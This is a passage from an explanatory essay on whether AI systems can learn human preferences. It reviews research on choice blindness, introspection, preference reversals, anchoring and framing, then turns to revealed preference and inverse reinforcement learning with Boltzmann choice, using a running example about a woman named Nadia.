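Abram Demski, who had earlier written about the same problem, replied that designers shouldn't impose a translation between the two pictures, because people have their own preferences about how to treat a mistaken concept. They often discover that something they valued isn't real, and they approve of some ways of adjusting more than others. He proposed that an AI should learn both what a person values and which beliefs she would endorse on reflection. Otherwise it might act on beliefs she has no reason to trust, such as the belief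 that the moon is made of blue cheese.

Wentworth thought this made a lot of sense, and it is a reasonable way to deal with the ghosts. But it makes a preference even harder to state, because the preference now includes how the person would revise her concepts after discoveries nobody has made yet. In an extreme case, one participant in the discussions with Nesov thought that reality might consist of all possible mathematical structures, and said he couldn't know his own preferences until he had worked out exactly what that meant.

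### People explain choices they did not make

Psychologists have tested whether people can answer everyday questions about preference, which are much smaller than the question of everything a person wants. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, or don't notice their own response. They can also notice both without realizing that one affected the other.

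Their study of stockings is an example of this last kind of mistake. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes how the researchers set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shopping mall. They asked passers-by to judge four pairs of nylon stockings that were supposedly different but in fact identical. People chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

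The shoppers didn't necessarily choose badly, even though they explained their choices badly. The four pairs were identical, so any choice was as good as any other and something had to break the tie. But trusting their explanations is risky. If a shopper says she chose a pair for its better knit, a helper might spend extra money on finely knitted stockings for her, although the knit played no part in her choice.

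Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues developed a way to test people's explanations even when the options really differ. The method uses what they call choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. Their 2006 paper, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was famous but had no active experimental programme.

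In the original experiment, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), a researcher showed each participant photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. According to the group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), on some trials the researcher had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the opposite face. The researcher then used a card trick to give the participant the face they had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

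Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to Wenbin Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, with as much emotion, detail and confidence as when they explained their real choices. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Digest* that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite or embarrassed to object.

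Two photographs of strangers may not differ much in attractiveness, so a swap might be easy to miss. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) therefore tested shoppers with jams and teas, secretly switching some of the samples they tasted or smelled. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

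Wu used the same method on the kind of comparison that companies use to train language models. Wu recruited 50 people online and had each of them compare 20 pairs of answers. On four of the 20 trials, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants didn't point out 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants didn't point out any.

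In one case, two answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the one that discussed Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate because it mentioned how bright the object is in the sky.

But the reasons people gave make the result look less extreme than the 91% suggests. Language models sorted all 200 justifications by the answer they drew on, and Wu reports a manual check of the results:

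| Written justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to trace to either | 71 | 35.5% |

About a third of the time, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice, although a different answer was in front of them. They clearly argued for the rejected answer in only about a fifth of cases. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation. Some people may therefore have noticed a swap without saying so, and Wu cites a recent study of pupil responses that also suggests this happens.

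Wu argues that this difference doesn't matter for training, because an annotator who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same bad data behind. That is true of errors in the record. But in ordinary annotation, people choose an answer and nobody swaps it afterwards, so missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. Wu's participants also agreed with the existing judgements in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Many of the pairs may have given them little reason to prefer either answer, and it is easy to lose track of a choice between two things that seem equally good. (Wu also tested how corrupted choices affect the models that learn from them.)

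The experiment could overstate or understate the effect. Professional annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. Writing a justification may have made people think harder, or it may have pushed them to produce a reason even when they had none.

A mistaken explanation can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which people later tended to choose the faces that researchers had falsely told them they preferred. In another, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which changed how they intended to vote. A helper who misreports a person's choice to her may therefore change her later choices, which would then seem to confirm the mistake.

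### People can often report what they weighed

The best recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They studied choices in which people trade off several features, such as the size, kitchen and traffic noise of a home to rent. They argue that many earlier researchers underestimated how well people understand how they make such choices, because the researchers assumed that everyone weighs every feature in the same thorough way. People often take shortcuts, so someone who accurately described hers would have seemed not to know how she had chosen.

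Each participant made 100 choices between two homes, or between two films, with a table listing nine features of each option. The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it. Participants then reported how much each feature had mattered to them and which shortcuts, if any, they had used. To check these reports, the researchers fitted statistical models to each participant's choices to find the weights and shortcuts that best explained them.

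A small example, with invented scores for the kitchens, shows how choices can reveal a method. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home *A* scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home *B* scores 0.3 and 0.8:

*A*: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.415

*B*: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.385

If she weighs everything, she usually takes *A*. One common shortcut is to give equal weight to every feature that matters, which gives *A* a total of 0.7 and *B* 1.1, so she usually takes *B*. Another is to look only at the most important feature, which favours *A*. One choice isn't enough to tell all these methods apart, but 100 choices usually are. When the researchers tested their procedure on simulated choosers, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

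People's reports matched the models well. The correlation between each participant's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship) averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

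People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported, for every shortcut, whether they had used it, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

These results alone don't prove that people can look into their own minds. Someone who has just made 100 choices could notice that she kept picking the larger home and conclude that size mattered to her. In two further studies, the researchers therefore showed a new group of people all the choices that an earlier participant had made and asked them to work out how that participant had chosen. Although only these observers were paid for accuracy, their correlations averaged 0.17 lower than the original participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32.

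People judging themselves may have had an advantage other than introspection, such as memories of past choices or theories about their own tastes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference in accuracy between them and observers. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers from a similar background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence isn't conclusive. Either way, a helper can learn things by asking people what mattered to them in choices like these that watching them doesn't reveal.

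Experts had not expected people to do this well. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and others in the field, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32. However, the experts predicted almost exactly how accurate people would be about their method.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate, so a helper can't tell whose reports to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

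These studies measure people's accuracy against a model of the person, which can itself be wrong. Morris and colleagues argue that the model's errors add noise, so people's true accuracy is probably higher than the reported figures. That holds if the model's errors are unrelated to the errors people make about themselves.

### Knowing past choices is not knowing the whole ordering

The stockings study and the home study don't contradict each other, because they tested different influences. The stockings study tested position, which few people would consider a reason to buy anything. In the home study, Morris and colleagues put the possible reasons in a table and asked about those. They also randomised which home appeared on which side, and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. A shopper could know exactly how much she cares about price and thickness and still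 not know that she favours whatever is on the right.

Together, the experiments suggest that people report best on considerations they know they are weighing, soon after a run of similar choices. They do worse with influences they wouldn't recognise as reasons, and they can lose track of individual choices that matter little to them. Real decisions rarely come with a table of features, and Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of what influences them without one, and may weigh features differently when they really rent a home than they do in the task.

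Someone can also report accurately how she chose without reporting what she wants on the whole. Nadia might correctly say that at seven that morning her craving outweighed everything else. Her colleague would then know why she took the cigarette, but not whether she would be glad of another. Morris and colleagues also asked participants how they thought people *should* make these choices, but didn't analyse those answers.

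The largest gap is between nine weights and a complete ordering. The statistical models assumed that no feature changes the value of another, which is reasonable for kitchens and traffic but wrong for Nadia's partner and the city. People can also only report on thinking they have already done. If Nadia spent a month looking at flats near the hospital, she could probably tell a letting agent accurately how much more she cares about a short walk to work than about a second bedroom. But nearly all of the comparisons in her complete ordering are between lives she has never considered, so she has no past choices to draw on and no weights to report.

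## Whether there is a settled preference to find

Nadia has no weights to report for lives she has never considered, but her ordering might still rank them, just as a program can have a definite output before anyone runs it. Or perhaps nothing in her mind ranks them until somebody asks, and she then puts an answer together on the spot. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. If the ordering already exists, better questions should bring a machine that learns from her answers closer to it, but if she builds it as she answers, the questions partly determine what it will be.

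### Two rankings of the same bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested whether people rank gambles the same way when they choose between them as when they put a price on each. One of their pairs was:

- *Safe bet*: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- *Long shot*: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

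On average, the safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. A person could reasonably prefer either. But a utility function gives each bet a single score, so someone who would rather play the safe bet should also want more money to give it up than to give up the long shot.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they later asked a higher price for the long shot, and 127 of the students did so every time they had chosen the safe bet. When students had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

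Careless answers can't explain this pattern. Suppose each student has one true favourite in a pair, the same in both tasks, but sometimes slips when choosing or pricing. Let *p* be the chance that the favourite is the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated *p*(1 − *p*) from how often each combination of answers occurred. That product can't be higher than 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, but it was 0.295 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. Even if *p* were one half, the closest possible fit, slips would produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions, which doesn't match the pattern. The students weren't indifferent either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

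Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people using different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, people start with the prize and adjust downwards, but not far enough. The safe bet's $4 needs almost no adjustment, while the long shot's $16 needs a lot. On average, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected payoff and the safe bets 7 cents below. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs, supported this account. The size of the possible loss affected only people's choices, and the size of the prize affected only their prices.

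Reversals were less common in the second experiment, where students said what they would pay to play each bet rather than what they would sell it for. This was also a less strict test, because utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices. In a third experiment, 14 students received long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers, then played the bets for money. They still reversed their preference in 56% of the cases where they chose the safe bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same thing among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including with bets that lose money on average.

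After the third experiment, the researchers tried to talk students out of their reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic released a transcript of an interview with one student, who had chosen a nearly certain 400 points over roughly a one-in-three chance of 1,600. He had priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein took him through a money pump like the stamp collector's, in which he pays 550 points for the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 401. He ends up with neither bet and 149 fewer points than he started with.

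The student saw the problem immediately, but he couldn't find an answer he was willing to change. He could cut his price for the long shot to 399, but he felt it was worth more. He couldn't raise his price for the safe bet, because 400 points was the most it could pay. And he wouldn't choose the long shot, because he would be happier playing the safe bet. Of the 11 students the researchers interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

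### Prices that depend on an irrelevant number

The bets were complicated, so people might have settled preferences but struggle to apply them to odds and payoffs. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec looked at simpler purchases in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could commit them to a real purchase.

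The researchers sorted the students into fifths by those two digits. Their average top prices for two of the products were:

| Last two digits | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 |

Students with the highest numbers offered more than three times as much for the keyboard as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. They seemed to have a firm ranking of the two products without knowing what either was worth to them in money.

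Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student whose number ends in 25 would accept anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. The range doesn't determine whether she should pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, but she has to answer, and she says yes. After that, the rare bottle must be worth more than $25 to her. Her later answers are consistent because they follow from the first, which could easily have been no.

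A student who had never used a cordless keyboard might have taken the number as a hint about its price. To rule out this kind of explanation, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant sound that people could hear before they priced it. They played a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds to 132 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They then asked some whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question with 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound again for different lengths of time. The average was about 40 cents in the 10-cent group, about 60 cents in the 50-cent group, and 44 cents in the group given no figure. Across their six experiments, the researchers found that experience didn't weaken the effect and that market forces didn't necessarily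 reduce it.

These results make orderly behaviour weaker evidence of an underlying preference than it seems. The economist Gary Becker observed in 1962 that shoppers picking at random from what they could afford would still buy less when prices rose, so this pattern doesn't show that shoppers are acting on stable values. Someone who remembers her past choices and tries to be consistent with them might also never contradict herself, even if her first choice was arbitrary.

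The experiments are much less informative about larger questions. Most people have no reason to decide in advance what half a minute of screaming is worth to them, and nobody has shown that an irrelevant number could make Nadia care less about her daughter.

### When the wording or the comparison changes

A doctor could tell Nadia that a treatment has a 60% chance of ending her smoking for good, or that it has a 40% chance of returning her to twenty cigarettes a day. Both descriptions cover the same possible futures with the same probabilities, so an ordering of world-histories cannot favour the treatment under one description and oppose it under the other. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people's answers change with the description.

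The best-known example comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1981 asked students how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

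Answers can also depend on what else is on offer. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately rated the first more favourably. People who saw them side by side preferred the second. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot, but easy to tell that a conviction is bad. The comparison gives people new information, so this change could be an improvement in judgement and not just an inconsistency.

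The same thing may happen with food. Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, found that the relative importance of a snack's attributes differed between rating snacks one at a time and choosing between them. Suppose chocolate has invented scores of 8 for pleasure and 2 for nutrition, and yoghurt has 6 and 7. If pleasure has a weight of 0.8 and nutrition 0.2, chocolate wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, yoghurt wins by 6.4 to 5.6. Someone could therefore know exactly how pleasant and nutritious both snacks are and still rank them differently in the two tasks.

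Most snack choices are more stable than this example suggests. In *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, 78% of people's choices agreed with overall ratings they had given beforehand, and 80% agreed with ratings they gave afterwards. If people made up their answers from nothing each time, their choices and ratings would agree much less often.

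### Whether the noise hides a signal

The LessWrong contributor cousin_it most directly challenged Nesov's claim that questions about preference have correct answers, in the comments on the post *the utility curve of the human population*. There, cousin_it described a person's preferences as a diagram, with a dot for each situation and arrows between them showing which she prefers. In any real person's diagram, some arrows are missing and others form loops. An ordering can't contain loops, so turning the diagram into one requires changing some of the arrows.

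Suppose someone prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. Removing one of these judgements breaks the loop, but the resulting order depends on which one goes:

- Without "*C* over *A*", the order is *A*, *B*, *C*.
- Without "*A* over *B*", it is *B*, *C*, *A*.
- Without "*B* over *C*", it is *C*, *A*, *B*.

Each order keeps two of her three judgements, and the diagram gives no reason to prefer one order over the others. The student in the transcript had a loop of this kind and disliked every way of breaking it. cousin_it doubted there was any single, well-defined way to break such loops for a whole person. He accepted that a machine maximising a utility function could imitate any human behaviour, but he wanted to represent the preferences themselves.

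Nesov replied that cousin_it was equating preference with choice, which is prone to whim. cousin_it answered that whims are all we can observe, and that the two of them disagreed about whether there is one correct way to turn whims into something coherent. Nesov answered that errors are noise and not part of the signal.

In that case, cousin_it said, Nesov needed at least a conceptual way to tell signal from noise. When cousin_it asked about an ideal market price, Nesov replied that he didn't understand market prices well enough to judge the comparison. He said he wasn't proposing a solution, and he thought a big part of the Friendly AI problem was working out what makes an answer correct.

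People disown their errors, which shows that some answers can be wrong, but not that one complete set of answers is right. Recognising an error requires some standard, but that standard may rule out only some of the possible orderings. A poet can know that a line is bad even when there is more than one good way to finish the poem.

The comparison with noise also has a weakness, because random noise cancels out over enough measurements and the effect of an anchor doesn't. If half the listeners had heard the 10-cent question and half the 50-cent question, the average price for the scream would have been about 50 cents. If nine in ten had heard the 10-cent question, it would have been about 42 cents. Recruiting more listeners would make either average more precise, but it would still depend on how the researchers divided them between the two questions.

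On the other hand, we can observe more than whims, including which answers people withdraw and what persuades them to do so. Nine of the 11 students changed something after the researchers explained the inconsistency, which suggests that they did not regard their first answers as final. However, their corrections are only more answers, given to an interviewer who was pressing them to be consistent.

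### Whether a rational chooser sits inside the person

Economists have had a similar argument because they often judge a policy or a market by whether people get what they prefer. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* points out that if people don't reliably know what they like, nobody can assume that voluntary trades make them better off. A common response is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

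In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach implicitly treats each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell, which distorts what the agent wants before it can act. Purifying someone's preferences would then mean removing the effects of the shell. They see no good psychological or philosophical reason to believe in the inner agent.

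Suppose Nadia is choosing between cake and fruit in the hospital canteen, and she takes whichever is at the front of the counter. She knows how both taste and how they affect her health, and she makes no logical error. A purifier, who tries to recover people's true preferences by correcting the errors in their choices, would say that the position of the food shouldn't matter, so her choice must be a mistake in one of the two arrangements. But removing the effect of position doesn't reveal which one. She may have no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of where they are placed.

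The best reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. When someone adds up a bill wrongly, there is a correct total even if no part of her mind knows it. Similarly, a purified preference could be the one she would have if she corrected her errors. This reply works well where we can identify an error independently. Tony, for example, would go to a different restaurant if he knew which was closer. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds when he priced a bet, so we have good reason to distrust his price.

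It works less well for the cake and the fruit. Arithmetic determines the total of a bill, but consistency requires only that Nadia choose the same food in both cases. To decide which food that should be, a helper would need a further reason, such as evidence about which choice she later regrets, and would have to assume that her regrets are a better guide than her appetite.

### What a learner should look for

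The evidence leaves open at least three views of what a machine would be learning. Suppose it asks Nadia to choose whether to take the hospital job, and she picks staying where she is, but when it asks what each option is worth to her in pounds a year, she gives a higher figure for the city.

On the *discovery* view, which Nesov holds, Nadia already has a correct ranking of the two lives, and at least one of her answers is wrong. The machine has to work out how each kind of question distorts her answers. For instance, it might infer that a question about money makes her think too much about salary, and it would then give more weight to her choice. This method can handle a consistent bias as long as the machine's designers understand that bias. The view explains why people withdraw answers, why nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, and why ratings predict most snack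 choices.

Anchoring is harder for the discovery view to explain, because it is unclear what an undistorted price would be. Even the people who heard no figure before pricing the scream had seen a range of possible payments on the screen, from 5 cents to a dollar. A defender can say that the true value depends on everything else the money could buy, which nobody can calculate in their head. This explanation fits the experiments, but it would also fit almost any other result.

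On the *construction* view, Nadia had no ranking of the two lives before the machine asked, so neither answer misreports one. Someone has to choose a good way to build a ranking from her reactions. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, has proposed a detailed procedure for building one. One reader commented that once designers have chosen the procedure and a model of the person, no "actual preferences" remain for the machine to check its result against. This reader thought the task was always to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong agreed that he was constructing a utility function rather than learning one, but preferred to say that people have no actual *consistent* preferences.

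The construction view easily explains why an arbitrary first price affects later ones, and why people who receive false reports of their choices sometimes go on to choose accordingly. It has more trouble explaining the stable rankings. If the students were building their preferences from scratch, something still led almost all of them to rank the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number. The view also needs a standard for what counts as a good construction. An attractive one is to model Nadia as she wants to be modelled, but the machine would have to ask her what she wants, and the wording of the question could affect that answer too.

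On the *pattern* view, a preference is a regularity in what Nadia does, says and would do across many situations. When we predict something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, we take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Such a regularity can be clear for some choices and absent for others. Nadia might choose her daughter's health over a cigarette however anyone put the question, but have no particular tendency to prefer a second bedroom to a shorter walk to work. The machine should then work out where her preferences are clear and leave gaps elsewhere, perhaps using a set of utility functions.

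Even a clear pattern may be visible only at one level of description. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* places human values at a level above biology and below population statistics. A machine trained only to predict people might do best by modelling their cells, and so never represent what they value. The level also affects what a machine does in new situations. Today, a machine that kept someone "healthy" and one that kept all her organs in their present state would do much the same things. With better technology, the first might offer her artificial organs, which the second would refuse to do.

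A reader objected that people's brains also work differently, yet people can learn the values of a foreign country reasonably well. The post's author replied that people who agree about every everyday case can still reach very different conclusions about unfamiliar ones, such as what a perfect society would be like. Someone who holds the pattern view would expect this, since people have formed few tendencies about situations they have never faced.

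Of the three views, the pattern view best explains why a person can have a firm ranking of two products and only a vague range of prices for each. It also suggests that the construction view is right about the gaps, where asking about a preference may create it. But it explains preference reversals less easily. If the students had lacked a preference between the bets, we might expect them to hesitate or to answer differently from one time to the next. The student in the transcript, however, chose the safe bet all three times and priced the long shot higher every time.

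A defender of the pattern view could say that he had two clear patterns, one for choosing and one for pricing. That describes his answers accurately, but it means his preferences depend on the form of the question as well as on the outcomes, so no single ordering of outcomes can represent them. If Nadia's answers about the city job are equally firm, the machine can't treat them as missing information and wait for more evidence. It can show her both answers and ask which she stands by, but if it asks her to choose between them, she may favour the answer she gave by choosing.

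## Inferring preferences from choices

Asking Nadia which of her answers she stands by may bias the result, so a machine could watch what she does instead. The easiest person to learn from would have a settled preference and always act on it correctly. Economists have worked out how much an observer could learn from such a person's shopping, which is much less than her whole preference ordering.

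### What error-free purchases reveal

Samuelson's approach starts from what a shopper could have bought but didn't. If Nadia buys basket *x* when she could have afforded basket *y*, she likes *x* at least as much as *y*. In the notation of *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), the test is whether *p* · *y* ≤ *p* · *x*, meaning that *y* would have cost no more than *x* at the prices *p* she faced. If *y* would have cost less, and she always has a use for the money left over, she must strictly prefer *x*.

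Suppose the hospital canteen sells apples and slices of cake, and its prices change from week to week. Here are two invented records of her purchases:

| Record | Week | Apple | Cake | She buys | She spends | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 cakes | £10 | £5 |
| Consistent | 2 | £2 | £1 | 3 apples, 1 cake | £7 | £8 |
| Inconsistent | 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 cakes | £10 | £8 |
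| Inconsistent | 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 cakes | £10 | £8 |

In the consistent record, Nadia spent £10 on two apples and four cakes in week 1, when three apples and one cake would have cost £5, so she prefers the first basket. In week 2 that basket would have cost £8 and she had only £7, so buying the other one doesn't contradict this preference. In the inconsistent record, she could have bought the other basket in either week and kept £2. Her purchase in week 1 implies that she prefers the basket with more cake, and her purchase in week 2 implies the opposite.

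With more than two purchases, an observer also has to look for longer loops. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules these out by requiring that if a chain of purchases ranks *x* at least as high as *y*, she never buys *y* when *x* would have cost less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that three conditions on a shopper's purchases are equivalent, in a theorem that *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states in full: the purchases satisfy GARP; they fit some utility function under which a small change could always improve a basket; and they fit a utility function that is continuous, always increases with more of any good, and is concave, which roughly means that it has diminishing returns. An observer therefore needs to check only GARP, which a computer can do quickly by linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities. *Revealed preference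 and revealed preference cycles* (2024) points out that purchases alone can never show that a shopper lacks diminishing returns, because any purchases that fit a function of the second kind also fit one of the third.

Afriat's method also builds a utility function. For each purchase, it looks for a score *u* and a positive number *λ*, the value of an extra pound that week. No other basket may score more than *u* plus *λ* times the extra money it would have cost. The score of any basket at all is then the lowest of these limits. Writing *w*₁ and *w*₂ for a basket's cost at the prices of weeks 1 and 2, two rules that fit the consistent record are:

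- *Rule A*: the smaller of 5 + (*w*₁ − 10) and 5 × (*w*₂ − 7)
- *Rule B*: the smaller of 10 + (*w*₁ − 10) and 10 × (*w*₂ − 7)

| Basket | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 cakes | 5 | 10 |
| 3 apples, 1 cake | 0 | 0 |
| 4 apples, no cake | −1 | 4 |

Under both rules, each of her purchases is the best she could afford, but the rules differ on whether she would swap her only slice of cake for a fourth apple. *Revealed Price Preference* shows that all utility functions that fit the record are guaranteed to rank two purchased baskets the same way only when a chain of purchases establishes that ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that even when the functions give the same order, their scores show only that order.

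A record can even pass the test without revealing anything. If Nadia had bought six apples and two cakes in week 1, and two apples and six cakes in week 2, she would have spent £10 each time, and each basket would have cost £14 in the other week. She could not have afforded the other basket in either week, so her choices could not have contradicted each other.

Nadia's purchases can fail the test only because it assumes that she always has a use for more. Without that assumption, an observer could explain any purchase by giving every basket a score of zero, since each basket would then be as good as any other. The same problem is worse when the observer tries to explain behaviour other than shopping.

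### From purchases to behaviour over time

Nadia may walk to work partly for what walking will do for her lungs in ten years. To learn from such behaviour, an observer has to consider where each action leads as well as what it is like at the time. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The usual inputs are:

- the states a person can be in and the actions available in each;
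- the probability that each action leads to each possible next state;
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later count *γ* times as much;
- a record of the states she was in and the actions she took;
- a human model, such as the assumption that she always takes the best action.

The method looks for a reward function *r* under which the assumed human model would act as the person did. With discounting, the total reward for a history is *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + ….

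The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the first algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. They hoped both to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents goals that a programmer could not easily write down. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Ng and Russell expected a reward function to describe behaviour much more briefly than a list of what to do in every state. It may also apply in states that the person never visited. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million trips to estimate travellers' route preferences for Google Maps. The resulting function had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

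Ng and Russell also observed that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. If every action gives Nadia no reward, all her actions are equally good, so whatever she did was a best choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give another example, a positive reward for whatever she does in each state and zero for everything else. Under that reward, she wants only to do what she already does, so a helper couldn't learn from it how to improve anything for her.

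Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Researchers who later developed probabilistic methods objected that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, and that it depends on things the observer has left out. If Nadia usually walks to work but drove last Tuesday, a reward function that always ranks walking above driving can't explain her choices unless the model of her behaviour allows for exceptions.

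### Boltzmann choice

The most common way to allow for them is Boltzmann choice, in which a person takes better actions more often but can take any of them. If *Q*(*a*) is the total discounted reward she can expect after taking action *a*, the probability that she takes it is

*P*(*a*) = exp(*βQ*(*a*)) / [exp(*βQ*(*a*)) + exp(*βQ*(*b*)) + …]

where the sum on the bottom runs over all the available actions. The number *β*, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably she takes the better one. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she almost always takes the best action.

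Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used this formula in 2007 for a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer gives each possible reward function a probability in advance, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour under that function, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a machine initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about Nadia's journey to work. On the health hypothesis, walking scores 1 point more for her than driving, and on the comfort hypothesis, driving scores 1 point more. She walks three times and drives once.

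| | *β* = 1 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of walking on a given day, if health | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Chance of driving on a given day, if health | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Chance of these four trips, if health | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Chance of these four trips, if comfort | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of health afterwards | 0.88 | 0.998 |

With *β* = 1, the health column is 0.731³ × 0.269 = 0.105, and the machine's new probability for health is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.014) = 0.88. Working with odds is quicker, because each walk multiplies the odds in favour of health by *e*^*β* and each drive divides them by the same amount. Three walks and one drive therefore give odds of *e*^(2*β*), which is about 7 to 1 for *β* = 1 and 403 to 1 for *β* = 3.

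Nadia made the same four trips in both columns. The machine ends up with either moderate doubt about her motive or almost none, depending on a number its designers chose in advance.

More trips would help the machine estimate *β* multiplied by the gap between the two scores, but not either number separately. If she keeps walking three times in four, the product is about 1.1. That could mean a gap of 1 and a *β* of 1.1, or a gap of 2 and a *β* of 0.55.

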